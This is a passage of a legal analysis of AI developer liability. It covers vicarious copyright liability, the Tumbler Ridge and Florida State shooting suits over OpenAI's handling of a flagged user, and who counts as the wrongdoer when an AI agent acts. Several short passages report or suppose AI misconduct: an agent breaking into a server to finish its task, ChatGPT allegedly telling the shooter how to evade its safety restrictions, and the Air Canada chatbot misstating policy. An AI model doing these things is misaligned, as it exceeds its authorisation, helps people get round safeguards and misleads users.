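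Authors and artists sued Google directly over the training of its models and also claimed that its parent, Alphabet, was vicariously liable because it allegedly oversaw Google's AI work. Sterne Kessler's *Vicarious Liability and AI* treats Alphabet's exit from the case as an example of the protection that separate corporations provide. Owning a company does not by itself show the practical ability to supervise a particular infringement.

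### Four ways to offer a model

A hosted chatbot with account bans fits the supervision requirement most easily, because its provider can block requests and usually reserves the right to close accounts in its terms of use. A provider that lets people use the chatbot without registering loses much of its power to exclude repeat infringers but can still block individual requests.

Suppose a greeting card company builds an app on a developer's model, and one of the app's customers uses it to copy a cartoon character. The developer may not know who the customer is, but it produces the image on its own computers and can refuse to, which gives it more direct control than Visa had. The card company can close the customer's account, so it may be vicariously liable too. An agreement that prevents the developer from storing prompts would make it harder for the developer to spot patterns, but a filter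 can block an image without storing anything.

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot in practice supervise the people who use them, even if its license forbids infringement. Tigar's reasoning about NVIDIA's tools would probably protect it. Another company that hosts the same weights can refuse requests, and is therefore exposed to liability. A developer that publishes weights and also sells hosted access would be exposed only for the hosted part, unless a court found that it controlled the rest in some other way.

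The seller of a model that runs on the user's own device may or may not be able to supervise its use. If the seller has no contact with the device after the sale, it resembles the maker of a video recorder. If the software needs a valid account and receives regular updates, the seller can cut off a user or change a filter, though it may not see any prompts. Under Napster, the seller would probably have to use the powers the system gives it. A copyright owner could report an account and ask the seller to disable it, but could not easily fault the seller for missing infringement that happened entirely on someone's phone.

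### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

A flat subscription is a developer's best defense on the benefit requirement. When a subscriber who pays $20 a month asks for song lyrics, the request adds nothing to the provider's revenue and slightly increases its computing costs. The copyright owner would have to show that people subscribed, stayed or upgraded because they could infringe. This may be possible for an image generator whose customers want famous characters, but it will be much harder for a chatbot that people use mostly for work and homework. A free service can still meet the requirement, because the courts counted Napster's growing user base as a benefit before it produced revenue.

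Usage fees tie a provider's revenue more closely to infringement. If a provider charges $10 for a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a song's lyrics take 400 tokens, it earns four-tenths of a cent for producing them. Ellison held that the benefit need not be a substantial share of the defendant's profits, and the ordinary minimum award in a copyright case is $750 a work. A provider could argue that it charges the same price for lawful text, but Green also charged the same percentage on legitimate records. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning helps the provider less because some of this revenue would disappear if users stopped infringing.

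Advertising falls between the two. More use usually means more advertisements, so a developer can earn extra money from an infringing conversation. The Eight Mile ruling shows that merely alleging advertising revenue may not be enough. A copyright owner would have a stronger case with records showing which advertisements appeared beside its characters and how much those advertisements earned.

A filter can also produce evidence about the benefit. If an image generator blocked famous characters and thousands of subscribers canceled that month, the cancellations would suggest that the characters had been a draw. If hardly anyone left, the provider would have good evidence that the characters had not been a draw. Midjourney's two-month block on animating some characters might provide this kind of evidence, if its records show how subscribers reacted. A developer that expects many cancellations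 therefore has a reason not to try a filter.

### Can developers choose to have no control?

One objection to the doctrine is that it favors developers who end contact with their users, because the continuing contact that lets a developer issue updates and ban users also helps prove that it can supervise them.

The objection describes the rule correctly but probably overstates its effect on large commercial developers. Hosting lets them charge for access and keep competitors from copying the model. Many customers also do not own computers powerful enough to run the largest models. A company that earns billions of dollars from hosting would not publish its most valuable product just to avoid a copyright claim that it might well defeat by showing that the benefit requirement is not met.

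Liability can more easily influence a commercial provider's smaller choices, such as whether to require accounts, how long to keep prompts, whether to build a copyright detector and how much power to reserve over its business customers' users. If the provider also has a smaller model that would earn little as a hosted service, liability could tip the decision toward publishing that model's weights, especially if the provider expects to make money in some other way. The rule hardly matters for a university that gives its model away, because the university will usually lack a direct financial benefit whether or not it keeps control.

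### Paying to use control, or giving it up

The benefit requirement protects many developers from unfair claims, but it also weakens their reason to monitor. The table shows the expected yearly cost to the developer whose users commit 1,000 infringements a year at $50,000 each, depending on how likely a court is to find a direct financial benefit. It assumes that the developer clearly has the power to supervise its users, and that monitoring costs $2 million and stops 400 infringements.

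| Chance that a court finds a direct benefit | Hosted, no monitoring | Hosted, with monitoring | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1m | $2.6m | $0 |
| 10% | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| 50% | $25m | $17m | $0 |

Monitoring pays for itself only if the chance is above 10%. A chatbot with flat subscriptions may well be below that, while an API with usage fees or an image generator known for famous characters could be above it. A developer that publishes the weights always avoids the liability but gives up the income from hosting.

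These figures assume that the developer pays for all 600 infringements it fails to stop. Napster could support a more generous rule, under which a developer that uses its power fully owes nothing for the infringements it misses. Hosting with monitoring would then cost $2 million in every row, and monitoring would be worthwhile once the chance of liability passed 4%. But a developer could nearly always make its filter stricter, so it could not be sure a court would find that it had used its power fully, and this uncertainty encourages over-blocking.

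Where a hosted developer is likely to benefit financially from infringement, vicarious liability gives it a financial reason to act on infringement it finds, which contributory copyright liability no longer does. At a 50% chance of liability, stopping one more infringement saves an expected $25,000. The developer could be liable without knowing about the infringement, so detecting it does not create the liability, though the developer's records may make the claim easier to prove. The developer has the same reason to use filters that work and bans that keep repeat infringers out. But a developer that has not yet built those controls may do better by keeping its power to supervise users limited, and one that has published its weights has no reason under this doctrine to monitor anyone.

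## What does a developer owe once its own monitoring flags a dangerous user?

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a ChatGPT user for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI also faces a suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, but the plaintiff in that case alleges that the company flagged nothing.

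Neither the copyright rules on supervision nor the intent test in *Cox* governs claims over violence. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege aiding and abetting, which is a secondary claim. Plaintiffs in both places also bring direct claims that OpenAI was negligent and that ChatGPT is a defective product.

### The user OpenAI banned

Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the first seven Tumbler Ridge suits in April 2026, alleges that a specialized safety team at OpenAI reviewed the shooter's account after an automated system flagged it. According to the firm, the team concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged OpenAI's leaders to notify the Canadian police, but the leaders overruled the team. The firm also alleges that the shooter then opened a second account and continued the same conversations, and that OpenAI again did nothing.

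OpenAI admits that it banned the shooter's first account, that the shooter opened another, and that it did not alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologized for the failure to alert them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), new suits filed in September allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for deciding whether to alert the police. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

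Thirty new plaintiffs sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia sued in September, also alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company said the cases involve British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. That list also suggests a causation defense. The plaintiffs would have to show that if OpenAI had called the police, someone could and would have stopped the shooting eight months later.

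In a later motion, OpenAI denied having any legal duty to report the shooter and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It also said that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The refusals are good evidence that OpenAI did not want to help the shooter. But if many of them came from the second account, the plaintiffs can ask why they did not lead to another review.

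In December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to seal the chats in the court file, except for tactical advice and material about living people. She has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

### The user OpenAI did not flag

Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the Florida State shooting, which killed her husband and one other person and wounded six. She alleges that ChatGPT helped Phoenix Ikner, the student charged in the attack, plan it. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Joshi also claims that OpenAI should have built safeguards to alert someone when the police may need to investigate (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

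According to News4JAX (2026), Joshi alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Ikner's beliefs and failed to flag the exchanges for human review. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. The plaintiff must usually show that the lender knew, or had reason to know, that this particular person was a risk, which is harder if the exchanges were never flagged.

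OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It told Martin that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged harm. In court it has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

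OpenAI cannot make the same argument about knowledge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, at least for what its reviewers read in June 2025.

### What an accomplice has to know

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the Supreme Court's main modern decision on civil aiding and abetting. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism law. The family alleged that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money but failed to remove it.

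The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It said that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated the Islamic State much like their billions of other users, and their algorithms recommended its videos the same way they recommended cooking videos. The family did not allege that the gunman had used any of the services to plan the attack. The Court compared the companies to a phone company, which does not become an accomplice to a drug deal just because its conference calls made the deal easier.

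The test weighs knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant that gave only slight help must have had a more culpable state of mind, and one whose help had little connection to a particular attack must have assisted the group more pervasively. The Court also left room for claims against a business that provides a routine service in an unusual way. It cited a 1943 case against a drug company that had supplied a doctor with far more morphine than a legitimate practice could use.

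*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied the same principles to gun makers. A federal statute protects them from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, but has an exception for makers that knowingly violate gun laws. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. It said they kept supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt, imposed too few controls on those dealers and designed some guns to appeal to cartels.

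The Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and it did not specify in its complaint which corrupt dealers they knowingly supplied. Most manufacturers sold to wholesalers rather than directly to dealers. The Court treated the manufacturers' lack of controls as a failure to act.

General knowledge that some users will plan violence is therefore not enough to make an AI developer liable, but the developer would be in a weaker position if an employee knew that a particular user was planning a particular attack and let the model keep helping. These two decisions interpreted federal statutes, and state courts can define their own torts differently. But California courts also generally require actual knowledge of the specific wrong and do not treat a mere failure to act as aiding and abetting.

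### Is answering a user different from hosting one?

The platforms in Taamneh hosted and recommended videos that other people had made. ChatGPT composes a new answer to each request. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), it can also draw on a user's past conversations through a memory feature that OpenAI introduced in 2024. If a user describes a planned attack and the model gives advice suited to the plan, that advice is much more closely connected to the attack than the recommended videos were to the attack in Taamneh.

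This difference matters most to whether the assistance was substantial. It matters less to whether the company had knowledge, because the model can answer without anyone there reading the exchange. OpenAI could also argue, as it does in Florida, that the user could have found the same facts elsewhere. That argument is stronger for general facts than for advice that combines them into a plan.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a discussion site had no duty to protect a user who died from fentanyl-laced heroin he had bought from someone he met there. The court reasoned that the site's recommendations and notifications treated all content alike and did not create the risk. That reasoning may not extend to chatbots, whose answers are harder to describe as neutral because they depend on what the user has asked for.

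Timing also weakens the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' aiding-and-abetting claim, because the company must know about the wrong when it helps. OpenAI's reviewers allegedly learned of the danger after the conversations on the first account, and the company then cut off that account. ChatGPT may have helped again through the second account, but the plaintiffs must connect that help to what the reviewers knew. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI had matched the two accounts and let the user continue. Carelessly failing to match them would support a negligence claim instead.

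The ban is also evidence that OpenAI did not want an attack to succeed. A court using Justice Sotomayor's reasoning in Cox could infer intent if OpenAI was nearly certain that a crime would follow, but a credible threat eight months before a shooting falls well short of that. So the aiding and abetting claim looks weaker than the negligence claims, even though the plaintiffs' allegations about what OpenAI knew are unusually specific.

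### The therapist's duty to warn

Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, even if they know of the danger. The main relevant exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient, but they soon released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the patient killed her in 1969.

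The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if the therapist should have determined this under the standards of the profession. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

California has since limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighborhood without saying which one. The court held that the county did not have to warn local parents, because there was no identifiable victim. Under a state statute, therapists can now be liable only when a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Chats that named a school or particular people would therefore help the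 Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty, according to IT之家. That duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI has no comparable professional relationship with its users. Tarasoff supports OpenAI on this point. The campus police had also learned that the patient might be dangerous, but the court held that they had no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with him or with the victim, Tarasoff.

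The plaintiffs can reply that some people confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, and that OpenAI had trained reviewers who judged the danger. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that, for Corley, a central issue was ChatGPT's interactions with someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties. This gives the comparison some force, but extending it to every chatbot user would greatly change the law. A court might be more willing to recognize a narrower duty that begins when a human reviewer concludes that a threat is credible.

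That narrower duty would make it risky to employ reviewers, because a company that never had a person read flagged chats would never trigger it. A duty that followed all of Tarasoff, including the part about what the therapist should have determined, would reduce the advantage of not reviewing chats. But courts would then have to decide how much a competent AI company ought to detect, without an established professional standard to use.

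The plaintiffs do not need a special relationship if ChatGPT itself made the shooter more dangerous, because the rule against liability for failing to protect strangers does not excuse a company from harm that its own carelessness helped create. According to The News International, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT suggested ways for the shooter to avoid its safety restrictions. If that is accurate, OpenAI's refusals on other occasions would not fully answer the claim. This theory depends on what the model said and how OpenAI designed it, so it applies equally to a company that flagged nobody.

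### Does starting to protect people create a duty to finish?

A company can also take on a duty by beginning to protect someone. Two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, contain the usual statement of this doctrine. Section 323 applies to anyone who undertakes to provide another person with a service they should recognize as necessary for that person's safety. They must use reasonable care if failing to do so would increase the risk of physical harm, or if the person relies on them.

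Section 324A extends the rule to third parties, which makes it the better fit for shooting victims. A defendant who carelessly performs a protective service can be liable to a third party in any of three situations:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the third party.
- The harm occurred because someone relied on the defendant's service.

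The first condition is hard to meet. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at an intersection where a planned traffic signal had not yet been installed. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim against private companies involved in the project because the delay had not increased the danger. OpenAI can similarly argue that its decision not to call the police left the people of Tumbler Ridge no worse off than if it had never monitored anyone.

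The plaintiffs could answer that banning the user increased the danger, perhaps by ending a conversation in which OpenAI could still see warning signs. That argument is speculative, particularly since the user returned on another account. The plaintiffs would also have difficulty showing reliance, because the victims and the local police probably did not know that OpenAI had reviewed the account.

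Reliance may be easier to prove in future cases. In an August 2025 blog post, two months after the ban, OpenAI said human reviewers examine conversations by users who plan to harm others, and it may refer a case to the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. After the shooting, it pledged better detection of banned users who return and procedures for referring potential threats to the police, according to The News International. A parent or school that reported a threatening user, then held off calling the police because of OpenAI's promise, would have a plausible reliance argument.

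The newer pledge seems to cover more than the older one, since a potential threat need not be imminent. The evidence rule on later safety measures should generally keep the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs from using the newer pledge to prove that OpenAI was at fault in 2025. The rule would not stop victims of later attacks from asking why OpenAI did not follow its own procedures, so a developer worried about liability has a reason to keep its published promises vague.

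### Federal law lets companies tell the police

The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. An exception allows, but does not require, a provider to give the contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress has required online services to report apparent child sexual abuse once they know of it, but it has not imposed a similar rule for threats of violence.

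The exception does not clearly cover a threat that is credible but not urgent. In June 2025 OpenAI might have doubted that a shooting was imminent enough to count as an emergency. The Act also defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local agency, so on a literal reading the exception does not cover disclosure to the Canadian police. OpenAI could have told the FBI and let the FBI contact the Canadian police.

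These limits may not matter, because it is unclear whether the Act covers chats with an AI model. OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats secret. According to IT之家, Corley found that OpenAI had shown neither that the Act applied to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI lacked the power to consent to disclosure. That finding concerned court records, but it weakens any argument that federal law prevented the company from calling the police. If other courts agree with Corley, developers will have more freedom to report threats and will find it harder to blame the statute when they do not.

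### Florida's case against OpenAI's promises

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on June 1, 2026. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes the case as the first suit by a state over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. The state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the Florida State gunman. *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting* (Rohrer, 2026) lists claims of negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and violations of product liability law. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation in April.

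Much of Florida's complaint concerns marketing. The Attorney General's Office cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The state argues that these claims were misleading because OpenAI knew of the dangers. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features to release.

The deceptive-practices claim does not depend on whether OpenAI flagged a particular user. If the claim succeeds, a developer could reduce its legal exposure either by improving its safeguards or by saying less about them. Saying less is cheaper, but it would leave parents and business customers with less information for choosing between products.

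### Is a company worse off for having looked?

Both sets of suits show that OpenAI can face claims whether or not it flags the user, but the claims are stronger when it does. A flag establishes when the company knew of the danger. If the company then told no one, the plaintiff has a simple story to tell a jury, especially if the company's own experts recommended calling the police. In Florida, Joshi must first persuade the court that OpenAI should have detected the danger, and then that it should have told someone.

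The comparison is imperfect because both cases involve OpenAI, which was already monitoring its users. A developer that had never monitored anyone might have a weaker defense in the Florida case than OpenAI does, because Joshi's design claim treats the missing alert itself as a defect. Neither court appears to have decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, so the strength of each claim remains a matter of judgment.

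A flag can create legal risk for a developer even when a reviewer decides it was mistaken. Edelson PC also represents a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce false psychological reports to harass her. She alleges that OpenAI's safety system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored his account. The alleged harm did not involve such weapons, but she still cites the flag in her complaint as a warning that OpenAI ignored.

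In the next example, a developer flags 100,000 accounts in a year. Its reviewers consider 1,000 serious and 99,000 doubtful. Ten users in each group will attack someone unless stopped, and each attack causes $50 million of harm. If the developer reports one of these users, the police have a one in five chance of preventing the attack. Each report of a user who would not have attacked costs $2,000 in police time and distress to the user.

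The developer's chance of having to pay for an attack might be 10% if it did not monitor, 2% if it reported the attacker, and 30% if it flagged the attacker but did not report them. These probabilities are guesses, and the table leaves out the cost of monitoring.

| Policy | Attacks prevented | Cost of needless reports | Net gain to society | Developer's expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | $0 | $0 | $100m |
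| Monitor and report only serious cases | 2 | $2m | $98m | $158m |
| Monitor and report everyone flagged | 4 | $200m | About $0 | $16m |

Reporting only serious cases is the best policy for society, but it costs the developer the most. Most of the $158 million in expected damages comes from the ten attackers in the doubtful group, whom the developer had flagged but had good reason not to report. The policy becomes cheaper than not monitoring if the chance of liability for not reporting a doubtful case falls below about 18%. If courts accepted the developer's reasons for not reporting and the chance fell to 2%, its expected damages would be $18 million.

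Courts may struggle to accept those reasons after a shooting, because the judge and jury see the one doubtful user who killed people, not the thousands who did nothing. A developer that expects this could report everyone. It could also make its detection system less sensitive so that it never flags doubtful users, which would lower the developer's chance of liability for each of those ten attackers from 30% to closer to 10%.

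### The cost of reporting too much

A mistaken police report would harm the user much more than OpenAI. People discuss violence with chatbots because they are writing a novel, are frightened by their own thoughts, or are angry but don't intend to act. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If AI companies sent the police 100,000 reports a year, officers would also have less time for serious threats, so the one-in-five chance of preventing an attack would probably fall.

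Some users would stop confiding in the chatbot if they thought it might report them. They might keep their privacy but miss any suggestion to seek help, and the developer would get fewer warnings. A dissenting judge in Tarasoff raised a similar concern about patients. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted different rules for therapists, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. This is one study, and other differences between states may explain part of the result. Chatbot users may also respond differently from patients, since a potential attacker could switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

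Users already have limited privacy in their chats. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Judge Stein rejected the company's privacy objection to handing over anonymized logs. The law firm Jones Walker says he relied on the fact that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. But giving lawyers anonymized logs under a court order intrudes on a user much less than sending a named person's conversations to the police.

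A rule that based liability on whether reviewers followed a reasonable written standard would handle these problems better than one that made every unreported flag a potential breach. The standard could require a report when reviewers find a credible threat to identifiable people, and allow a warning or a ban in other cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's reviewers found such a threat in June 2025, in which case this standard would have required a report. OpenAI would have a defense in cases where its reviewers had reasonably judged a user's threats to be fantasy.

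Current aiding-and-abetting law gives a developer a strong reason to stop helping a user once its staff know of a specific plan, but little reason to look for such plans. The direct duties could encourage monitoring if courts hold companies responsible for dangers they should have detected. If courts impose a duty only after a human reviewer has identified a threat, developers will have a reason to review fewer conversations and to report nearly everyone whose conversations they do review. Refusal training and filters are safer investments under either approach, because they reduce the help a violent user can get and don't require anyone at the company to decide whether to call the police.

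## Who is the wrongdoer when the model itself writes the output or takes the action?

A secondary claim fails without a primary wrongdoer. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to a shooter, and the victim of a phishing email can point to a fraudster. But a chatbot may copy a news article in reply to an innocent question, and an agent may break into a company's computers when nobody asked it to. The victim then has to show that the developer itself did something wrong.

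### Who makes the copy when a machine obeys a command?

Direct copyright infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so early internet companies risked liability for every file that passed through their computers. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of Scientology had posted the church's writings to an online discussion group, and Netcom's equipment had copied the posts automatically. A federal judge in California held that Netcom had not infringed directly, because direct infringement requires some element of "volition or causation" and a customer had merely used Netcom's system to make the copies. Courts now call this the volitional conduct requirement. The church could still pursue Netcom for contributory infringement because Netcom had not acted on the church's complaint.

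The Second Circuit applied the requirement to television in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Cablevision let its customers record programs on the company's servers instead of on a box at home. The court held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. It contrasted asking an employee to copy something with giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. It also compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier.

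Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes a reply, now makes a similar argument. In 2026 it asked a New York federal judge to narrow CNN's suit, saying it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. The judge must follow *Cartoon Network*, which helps Perplexity.

The comparison with a video recorder is weak, though. Cablevision's customer picked a particular program and got exactly that. If someone asks Perplexity what happened at a summit and the reply repeats three paragraphs from CNN, Perplexity's software, not the user, picked the source and the passage. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on this distinction in his 2014 dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, a case about streaming television. He wrote that a copy shop's customers choose what to copy, whereas a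 video-on-demand service chooses the programs it offers and so acts volitionally.

Perplexity could answer that nobody at the company chose the CNN article, since its engineers wrote only general instructions for finding and summarizing pages. If so, and the user did not choose it either, no one infringed directly. CNN would also have no secondary claim, because it could not identify an infringing user, and even if it could, *Cox* would require proof of intent. Judges will probably resist that result, and they could avoid it by holding that a company acts volitionally when it designs a system to select and rewrite other people's articles. In *MiniMax*, the judge let the studios' direct claims over AI images proceed alongside the secondary ones.

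A user who types "give me the full text of this CNN article" looks much more like Cablevision's customer. The primary wrongdoer could therefore change from one prompt to the next, even with the same product.

The requirement gives companies some reason to keep employees away from outputs. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld direct liability for nearly 4,000 photographs that a real estate website's moderators had selected and tagged, but not for many others that its system had handled automatically. An AI company whose staff picked images for a public gallery could be directly liable for them too. A filter that blocks outputs should be safer, because a company that blocks a picture isn't choosing to copy it.

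### What courts in Munich and London decided

European judges have been more willing to hold the provider responsible for what its model produces. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had repeated the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs. The Munich Regional Court rejected that argument in November 2025 because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the model, while the users' simple prompts did not dictate the words. The court also held that the model contained copies of the lyrics because it had memorized them in its parameters.

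The simplicity of the prompts was important to this reasoning. A user who extracted the lyrics with an elaborate series of instructions might bear more of the responsibility. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled mostly for Stability AI in a suit by Getty Images, a photo agency. Getty had dropped its claims over training because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was for "secondary infringement", which in British law means dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing them, rather than being liable for someone else's wrong. Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's images. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

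The two courts disagree about whether a trained model can be a copy, although they considered different models and evidence. They are closer to agreeing about outputs. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images bearing Getty's watermark, and Getty won a narrow trademark ruling over those images. Stability argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. Smith held the company responsible where it had offered the model through its own service, partly because it controlled the training data. She did not hold it responsible for early versions that a university research group had posted for download.

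Getty had also dropped its claim over copyrighted outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. If the provider is the infringer, a filter helps it directly by reducing the number of infringements. The provider also gains little by avoiding knowledge of them.

### Why a model is not an employee

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself, which makes employment an attractive model for AI agents. Courts first look at whether the hiring party controls how the work is done or only the result. A restaurant that sets its delivery driver's hours, route and procedures employs the driver. If it hires a moving company to take away its old ovens, the movers are independent contractors, and the restaurant is generally not liable for their carelessness. It may still be liable if it chose a contractor it should have known was incompetent,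 or if the work was unusually dangerous, such as blasting.

The restaurant is liable only for an employee's wrongs within the scope of the job, such as hitting a cyclist on the way to a customer. Where the scope is unclear, many American courts ask whether the employee was trying, at least in part, to serve the employer.

An AI agent would meet the control test more easily than any human worker, because the developer trains its behavior and whoever runs it can rewrite its instructions or stop it at any moment. An agent that breaks into a server to finish an assigned task could also be acting within the scope of its work, since it is still doing the job, though by forbidden means.

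The missing element is the employee's own wrong. The driver owes the cyclist a duty of care, and the cyclist can sue the driver as well as the restaurant. Software has no legal duties and no money, and nobody can sue it. Many wrongs also require knowledge or intent, which the law attributes only to people and organizations. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even when the program malfunctions unexpectedly.

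This leaves victims worse off when a company replaces workers with software. If a call center employee carelessly gives a customer's account number to a thief, the customer can recover from the employer by proving the employee's carelessness. If an AI agent does the same thing, the customer may have to prove that the company was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. That is harder to prove, and the company holds most of the evidence.

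### Judging AI by what a reasonable person would do

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts apply objective standards to an AI system's behavior instead of looking for its intentions. Courts could compare the behavior with the conduct of a reasonable person, or assume that the system intended the foreseeable results of what it did. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not get a lighter duty of care by using a program in place of a person.

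If a research assistant found a rival company's password online and used it to copy a database, that would clearly be wrongful. If an AI agent did the same thing, a court following Ayres and Balkin could find that a reasonable person would have known the access was unauthorized, without deciding whether the agent understood that it was trespassing. The court could then consider whether the company behind the agent is liable.

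Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) argues that reasonable people may not be able to predict how AI will fail. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may have no way to tell which of its answers is wrong, so it is hard to call the doctor careless for accepting it. Ayres and Balkin partly address this difficulty by also placing duties on designers. Even if nobody can predict the next failure, a designer can measure how often a system fails and reduce the rate.

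A standard based on ordinary people is also awkward to apply to a model. A model can search a million files for a stolen password faster than any employee, yet miss something obvious to a child, so the standard would be too lenient for some tasks and too strict for others. Courts could compare a system with similar AI systems instead, but if those were all unsafe, an unsafe system would meet the standard.

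*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, went further, arguing that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves and that developers should design agents to obey them. An agent that breached its duties could then be the primary wrongdoer that is otherwise missing, which would strengthen the comparison with employment. The agent still could not pay damages, so the practical effect would depend on which company had to pay them.

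Whether courts judge the developer's conduct or the AI agent's strongly affects the developer's incentive to monitor. If courts judge the developer's care, a developer that monitors well can escape liability for the occasional failure. If they judge only the agent's behavior and make the developer pay whenever the agent falls short, the result is close to strict liability. The developer would then have reason to prevent failures but also, as Arlen and Kraakman showed for employers, to avoid keeping records that help victims identify it. Ayres and Balkin's framework allows either approach, so a court adopting it would still have to choose.

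### Developer, deployer or user?

In the best-known attempt to blame the software, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterward, which was not the airline's policy, and he later sought a refund. A British Columbia tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

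The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, but its reasoning is simple enough that other courts could adopt it. Air Canada had offered the chatbot to its customers without taking reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The airline was directly liable, so Moffatt did not have to prove anything about whoever built the chatbot.

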